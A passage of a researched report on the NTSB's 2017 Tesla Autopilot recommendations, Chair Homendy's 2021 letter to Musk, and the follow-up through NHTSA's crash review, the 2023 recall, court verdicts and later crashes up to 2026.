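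Hawkins also wrote that, according to Homendy, Tesla's failure to respond had led to additional crashes. She does not make that claim in any of the passages that he or the other reporters quoted. Jalopnik wrote only that Tesla did not reply and that another crash happened in the meantime. An article from the IET, a British engineering institution, said that problems with the system had caused "multiple fatal crashes", which leaves out the inattentive drivers and, in Florida, the truck drivers who failed to yield. It also said that nobody had been at the wheel in the Spring crash, but the NTSB (2021) had reported on 21 October that someone was in the driver's seat.

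Before Homendy wrote her letter, the NTSB had already said that a missing safeguard can contribute to a crash. In its February 2021 comments, it attributed the Delray Beach crash to "Tesla's lack of appropriate safeguards and NHTSA's inaction", a blunter statement than its formal finding, which begins with the truck driver.

Delray Beach is also the only one of the three fatal crashes that fits the claim well. The Williston crash happened before the recommendations. The Mountain View crash happened on a freeway less than six months after them, probably too soon for Tesla to have developed and installed better driver monitoring. Tesla had 17 months before the Delray Beach crash and could probably have introduced a lockout through a software update, because its cars could already distinguish types of road.

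### Whether the findings apply to FSD

All three fatal crashes happened before Tesla released the FSD beta in late 2020, so they provide no evidence of how that software performed. Teslarati, a news site that covers Tesla, found it "rather interesting" that the 2017 recommendations were about Autopilot's driver monitoring, while Homendy was now criticizing FSD.

This is a weak defense against H-17-42. The NTSB addressed its recommendations to makers of Level 2 systems in general, and Tesla said FSD, like Autopilot, was a driver-assistance system that required constant attention. If anything, supervision is harder on city streets, where the driver has to watch for pedestrians, cyclists and cross traffic.

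H-17-41 is harder to apply to FSD. Tesla was designing FSD for city streets, so restricting it to the conditions Tesla designed it for would have excluded little. The recommendation could prevent drivers from using a system outside those conditions, but it gave the NTSB no way to object that a company had designed its system for too wide a range of them.

Homendy's argument about FSD seems to be that Tesla was giving customers a more ambitious system before it had shown that it could keep drivers attentive, or keep them off unsuitable roads, with a simpler one. That criticism is fair even without any FSD crashes, but it does not establish how dangerous the beta was.

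Homendy argued less carefully on CNBC's *Squawk Box* after sending the letter. When the host mentioned Musk's comment that FSD beta users must be extremely vigilant, she replied, "That's not enough," and said that a company has a design flaw if it markets something as full self-driving when it is not and people misuse it. A misleading name can encourage misuse, but a new name would not have made the car better at detecting a distracted driver, the improvement the NTSB had asked for in 2017.

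### How Tesla and the press responded

Homendy set no deadline, and she had no power to impose a penalty or order a change. The NTSB had already graded Tesla's response as unacceptable, so its main remaining means of pressure was publicity. NHTSA, by contrast, could require Tesla to answer questions. That Monday, the agency disclosed that Tesla had met a 22 October deadline with a partial response to mandatory questions about Autopilot and had asked for all of it to be kept confidential (Insurance Journal, 2021).

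Tesla did not immediately respond to Reuters. AP left messages with Tesla, which Krisher noted had disbanded its media relations department. Most of the coverage presented the letter as a rebuke. Jalopnik wrote that it might signal a tougher approach from the NTSB, but left open whether any regulation would follow.

That month, many of Tesla's supporters were objecting to NHTSA's new adviser, Missy Cummings, an engineer who had criticized Tesla on Twitter. More than 28,000 people signed a petition asking for a review of her appointment. It cited her tweets and her shares in Veoneer, a company working on lidar, the laser sensors that Musk had dismissed as "a fool's errand". Cummings resigned from Veoneer's board on the day Homendy wrote to Musk, and she deleted her Twitter account amid the criticism. According to Teslarati, Homendy said Tesla's fans were using the affair to distract from the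 company's safety problems.

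## What followed, from 2021 to 2026

Tesla is not known to have replied to the two recommendations. The last dated statement on this is from the day after Homendy's letter, when Insurance Journal reported that the company had "never officially responded".

At least one of the two recommendations is still open. In its March 2026 report on the fatal Ford crashes in Texas and Pennsylvania, the NTSB graded H-17-42 "Open—Acceptable Response" for five carmakers and "Open—Unacceptable Response" for one. It did not name that carmaker, but Tesla was the only recipient with that grade in February 2021. A footnote on H-17-41 gives no grade, so Tesla's latest dated grade on that recommendation is "Unacceptable", from February 2021.

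Tesla may have replied despite these grades, because the NTSB would also grade a reply it rejected as "Unacceptable". The NTSB has not closed the file on Tesla for lack of an answer, though in the same report it did so for SAE International over the 2020 request on driver-monitoring standards.

### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

Tesla did change its cars under pressure from NHTSA. The agency opened its investigation in August 2021 over 11 crashes at scenes where emergency crews were working, and added a twelfth later that month, so Homendy's October letter cannot have prompted it. In 2022 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it decides whether to seek a recall, and looked more broadly at how Autopilot kept drivers engaged. The NTSB had asked for much the same evaluation in recommendation H-20-2, and now grades NHTSA's response to it as acceptable. NHTSA's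 summary of the case mentions neither H-20-2 nor the letter.

That summary, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), describes a review in two parts. For 446 crashes between January 2018 and August 2022, investigators studied video from the cars' cameras, crash recorders and data logs. For another 510, up to August 2023, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, with video and logs for only some of the crashes. They sorted all 956 by what had happened:

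| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip, often on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver apparently switched off the steering by accident, leaving cruise control on | 111 | 0 |
| The car was using the FSD beta | 75 | 1 |
| Excluded: another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Excluded: NHTSA could not determine what happened | 131 | 4 |
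| Excluded: Autopilot was not fully engaged, or was unrelated | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

The 956 crashes were those in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA excluded 377 of them and based its analysis on three types of crash, which accounted for 467.

The frontal crashes killed 14 people and provide the best evidence on driver attention. In 109 of them, investigators could determine how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 in which it would have been visible for at least ten. Only eight drivers would have had less than two seconds. In a larger group of 135 incidents, 82 percent of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. NHTSA noted that drivers had crashed while meeting Tesla's criteria for engagement.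 The NTSB had reached the same conclusion about steering torque in 2017, based on a single crash.

One of the crashes closely resembles those in Williston and Delray Beach. In July 2023, a Model Y traveling at highway speed near Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. The crash, on a rural highway with cross traffic, was fatal. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time. This is the clearest case since the letter in which a lockout under H-17-41 might have mattered.

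The review does not show how often Autopilot crashes. Tesla's cars mostly notify the company only when an airbag or a similar device fires, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes. Comparing Tesla with its competitors is harder still, because most of them learn of a crash only when a customer files a claim. The NTSB found that Tesla filed 2,439 crash reports for Level 2 systems under a federal order between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85 percent of the total. It attributed much of the gap between Tesla and other companies to Tesla's better reporting.

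NHTSA based its defect finding on how avoidable the crashes were, so the finding did not depend on a crash count. But the agency did not report how often drivers without Autopilot hit something that had been visible for five seconds. Its figures are strong evidence that Tesla's checks failed to keep these drivers attentive, but weak evidence on whether Autopilot caused more crashes than it prevented.

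NHTSA also tested competing systems and called Tesla "an industry outlier". In the other cars, lane-centering paused when the driver nudged the steering wheel, then resumed. Autopilot resisted the nudge and then switched Autosteer off, which NHTSA thought could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

### How the recall compares with the recommendations

NHTSA began presenting its concerns to Tesla on 16 October 2023. On 12 December Tesla filed recall 23V-838, which covered about two million cars, every model it had equipped with Autopilot. It acknowledged that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update in five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) sets out:

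| Problem | What Tesla changed | Related recommendation | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers can switch off the steering without noticing | Optional setting in which steering by hand also ends cruise control, so the car slows noticeably | Neither directly | Off by default on recalled cars |
| Autopilot works off the highway | Stricter attention checks when approaching traffic controls there | H-17-41 | Autopilot still engages on these roads |
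| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring in the first moments | H-17-42 | Tesla later altered its sensitivity |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | One-week suspension after three or five forced shutoffs, depending on whether a cabin camera is available | H-17-42 | Applies only after repeated lapses |
| Alerts are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the center screen | H-17-42 | Model 3 and Model Y only |

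The recall did not do what the NTSB had asked in H-17-41. Drivers could still engage Autopilot off the highway after the update, although NHTSA had listed this as a problem. Tesla asked drivers to pay more attention in some off-highway locations rather than limiting where the system worked. That has some value at a traffic light, but it would probably have done nothing in the Delray Beach crash, where the truck came out of a private driveway.

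Tesla did considerably more on H-17-42. The week-long suspension is a real penalty, and both ignored and frequent warnings can count toward it. This partly closes the loophole that let drivers cancel each warning by touching the wheel. But the update added no new way of sensing attention, and cars without a cabin camera still relied on the steering wheel.

### The inquiry into whether the recall worked

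On 25 April 2024, the date of its crash review, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall. Its opening notice, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), cites 20 crashes of cars that already had the update and records no injuries in them. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of grip and five involved an accidental steering override. All three types had also occurred in the earlier crashes.

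Twenty crashes in a little over four months may be an improvement. NHTSA's review had counted 216 crashes of these three types in the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month. But the 20 came from a preliminary search, and NHTSA did not say how many cars had installed the update or how far they had driven. In its letter of 6 May, NHTSA demanded these figures from Tesla, including weekly mileage on Autopilot with and without the remedy, which would let it calculate a crash rate for each.

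In NHTSA's tests with the cabin camera covered, technicians found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. They also found that a driver could turn the optional steering setting on or off while driving. The agency asked Tesla why it had released two other safety updates outside the recall, one for skidding on wet roads and one for collisions in turn lanes.

No outcome of the inquiry is known. The latest documents that can be dated are from April and May 2024, and they do not link the inquiry to Homendy's letter.

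### NTSB reports in court and the Key Largo verdict

Section 1154(b) of Title 49 of the US Code bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in a suit for damages "resulting from a matter mentioned in the report", so people injured in a crash cannot present the board's findings to a jury. The rule leaves the court to decide who was at fault and lets companies cooperate with investigators without helping to build a case against themselves. NTSB regulations do allow the use of investigators' factual reports, which contain data and measurements but do not state a probable cause.

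The wording plainly keeps the Williston report out of a suit over the Williston crash. It is less clear whether the wording also keeps the report out of a suit over a crash the report never mentions, or whether it covers a letter from the chair to a chief executive. A judge could still exclude the report or the letter on ordinary grounds, such as hearsay.

In April 2019 a Model S on Autopilot ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. The driver had been reaching for his phone and had his foot on the accelerator. The NTSB did not investigate the crash. On 1 August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, and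 in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

The verdict does not show whether the NTSB's requests influenced the jury. The 2017 recommendations would have been more useful evidence for the plaintiffs than Homendy's letter, because Tesla received them 19 months before the crash and they are relevant to what it knew at the time. Homendy wrote her letter two and a half years after the crash.

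### The NTSB turns to the regulator

In March 2026 the NTSB issued new recommendations on partial automation to the Department of Transportation, NHTSA and Ford, but none to Tesla. In the one most important for Tesla, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require effective driver monitoring in every new car capable of Level 2 driving. If NHTSA agreed, Tesla would have to comply even if it never answered the NTSB's letters.

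The new request is also much more specific than H-17-42, because the Ford crashes had shown how a camera can fail. In San Antonio, the driver looked at the road for one of the last five seconds, in three short glances, and the system classed him as attentive. In Philadelphia, the driver was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel, where the camera could not distinguish looking at the phone from looking at the road. The NTSB asked for systems that add up short glances away from the road and recognize a phone in the driver's line of sight. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing program, already expects a warning when the driver looks away for three seconds, or for a total of ten seconds within any thirty.

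Ford had also limited its hands-free mode roughly as H-17-41 recommends, allowing it only on highways that Ford has approved and mapped. The NTSB praised this limit because it does not depend on the driver's compliance. It shows that a lockout by road is practical. But both crashes happened on approved highways, and Ford still lets drivers use its hands-on mode on most roads with adequate lane markings. The NTSB observed that "substantial implementation differences" between manufacturers remained, and contrasted Ford's restrictions with the reliance on drivers it had found in its Tesla investigations. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the concerns about Ford applied to other carmakers' systems too.

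"We cannot take a hands-off approach to hands-free driving," Homendy said of the findings, according to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*. She was calling on manufacturers and regulators in general. No statement by her about Tesla's failure to reply has been found from later than the weeks around the 2021 letter.

### What Tesla sells in 2026

Tesla has largely retired the Autopilot name in the United States. RTTNews reported in June 2026 that it had done so earlier that year, after California regulators argued that the name could mislead buyers. In January, Tesla also stopped including Autosteer with new cars in the United States and Canada. They now come with Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, and buyers who want the car to steer must subscribe to Full Self-Driving (FSD). Older cars keep Autopilot. Tesla has also added "(Supervised)" to the Full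 Self-Driving name, which Homendy had called misleading in 2021. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) attributes that change to complaints from experts and regulators in general, without mentioning her.

The question behind H-17-41 has changed for new cars. Tesla now sells a system intended for almost any road, including residential streets, instead of a highway system that drivers could take onto unsuitable roads.

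That makes driver monitoring more important. FSD monitors the driver mainly through the cabin camera, which is closer to what the NTSB asked for in H-17-42 than steering torque was. It is unclear how strict Tesla intends to be. In December 2025 Musk wrote on X that the latest version would let drivers text, depending on the traffic around them. Tesla's own description of the system requires the driver to supervise the car, which a driver reading a message is not doing.

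NHTSA has two wider investigations of FSD under way. It opened one in October 2024 over crashes in fog, glare and other poor visibility, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026. NHTSA lists nine such crashes, one of them fatal, and the Associated Press reported that the investigation could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles. The other, opened in 2025, concerns 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while running FSD.

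### The crash in Katy, Texas

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Model 3 drove down a residential street in Katy, near Houston, at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. At the junction where the street ended, the car went straight on through the brick wall of a house, killing Marta Avila, 76. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. Within days, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote on X that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down, TTNews (2026) reported.

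The car's data supported Elluswamy on the main point. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary account released on 15 July, the driver had engaged FSD and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent. The Associated Press took this to suggest that the software was not to blame, but the NTSB has not determined a probable cause. The pedal data explain the car's speed but not why the driver pressed the accelerator.

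Neither recommendation clearly applies to this crash. Limiting FSD to the roads it was designed for would not have kept it off this street. Better monitoring might have helped if the driver was distracted or confused about who was in control, but the NTSB has not said what he was doing. The agency does not mention the 2017 recommendations or Homendy's letter in its preliminary account. It lists Tesla as a party to the investigation, a status the company lost in the Mountain View case in 2018.

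Police arrested the driver for manslaughter on 1 July, and he had not entered a plea by mid-July, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). Avila's family has sued Tesla. Section 1154(b) will keep the NTSB's eventual report out of that suit, but not the factual data from the car. The override will help Tesla's defense but may not decide the case, since the driver in Key Largo had also been pressing the accelerator.

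In early September, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reported on two deaths in crashes where the Teslas had been stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Christopher Hart had warned in 2017 that Autopilot's last response to an inattentive driver was to stop the car in its lane. It is unknown whether that happened in these crashes, because Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops from its reports.
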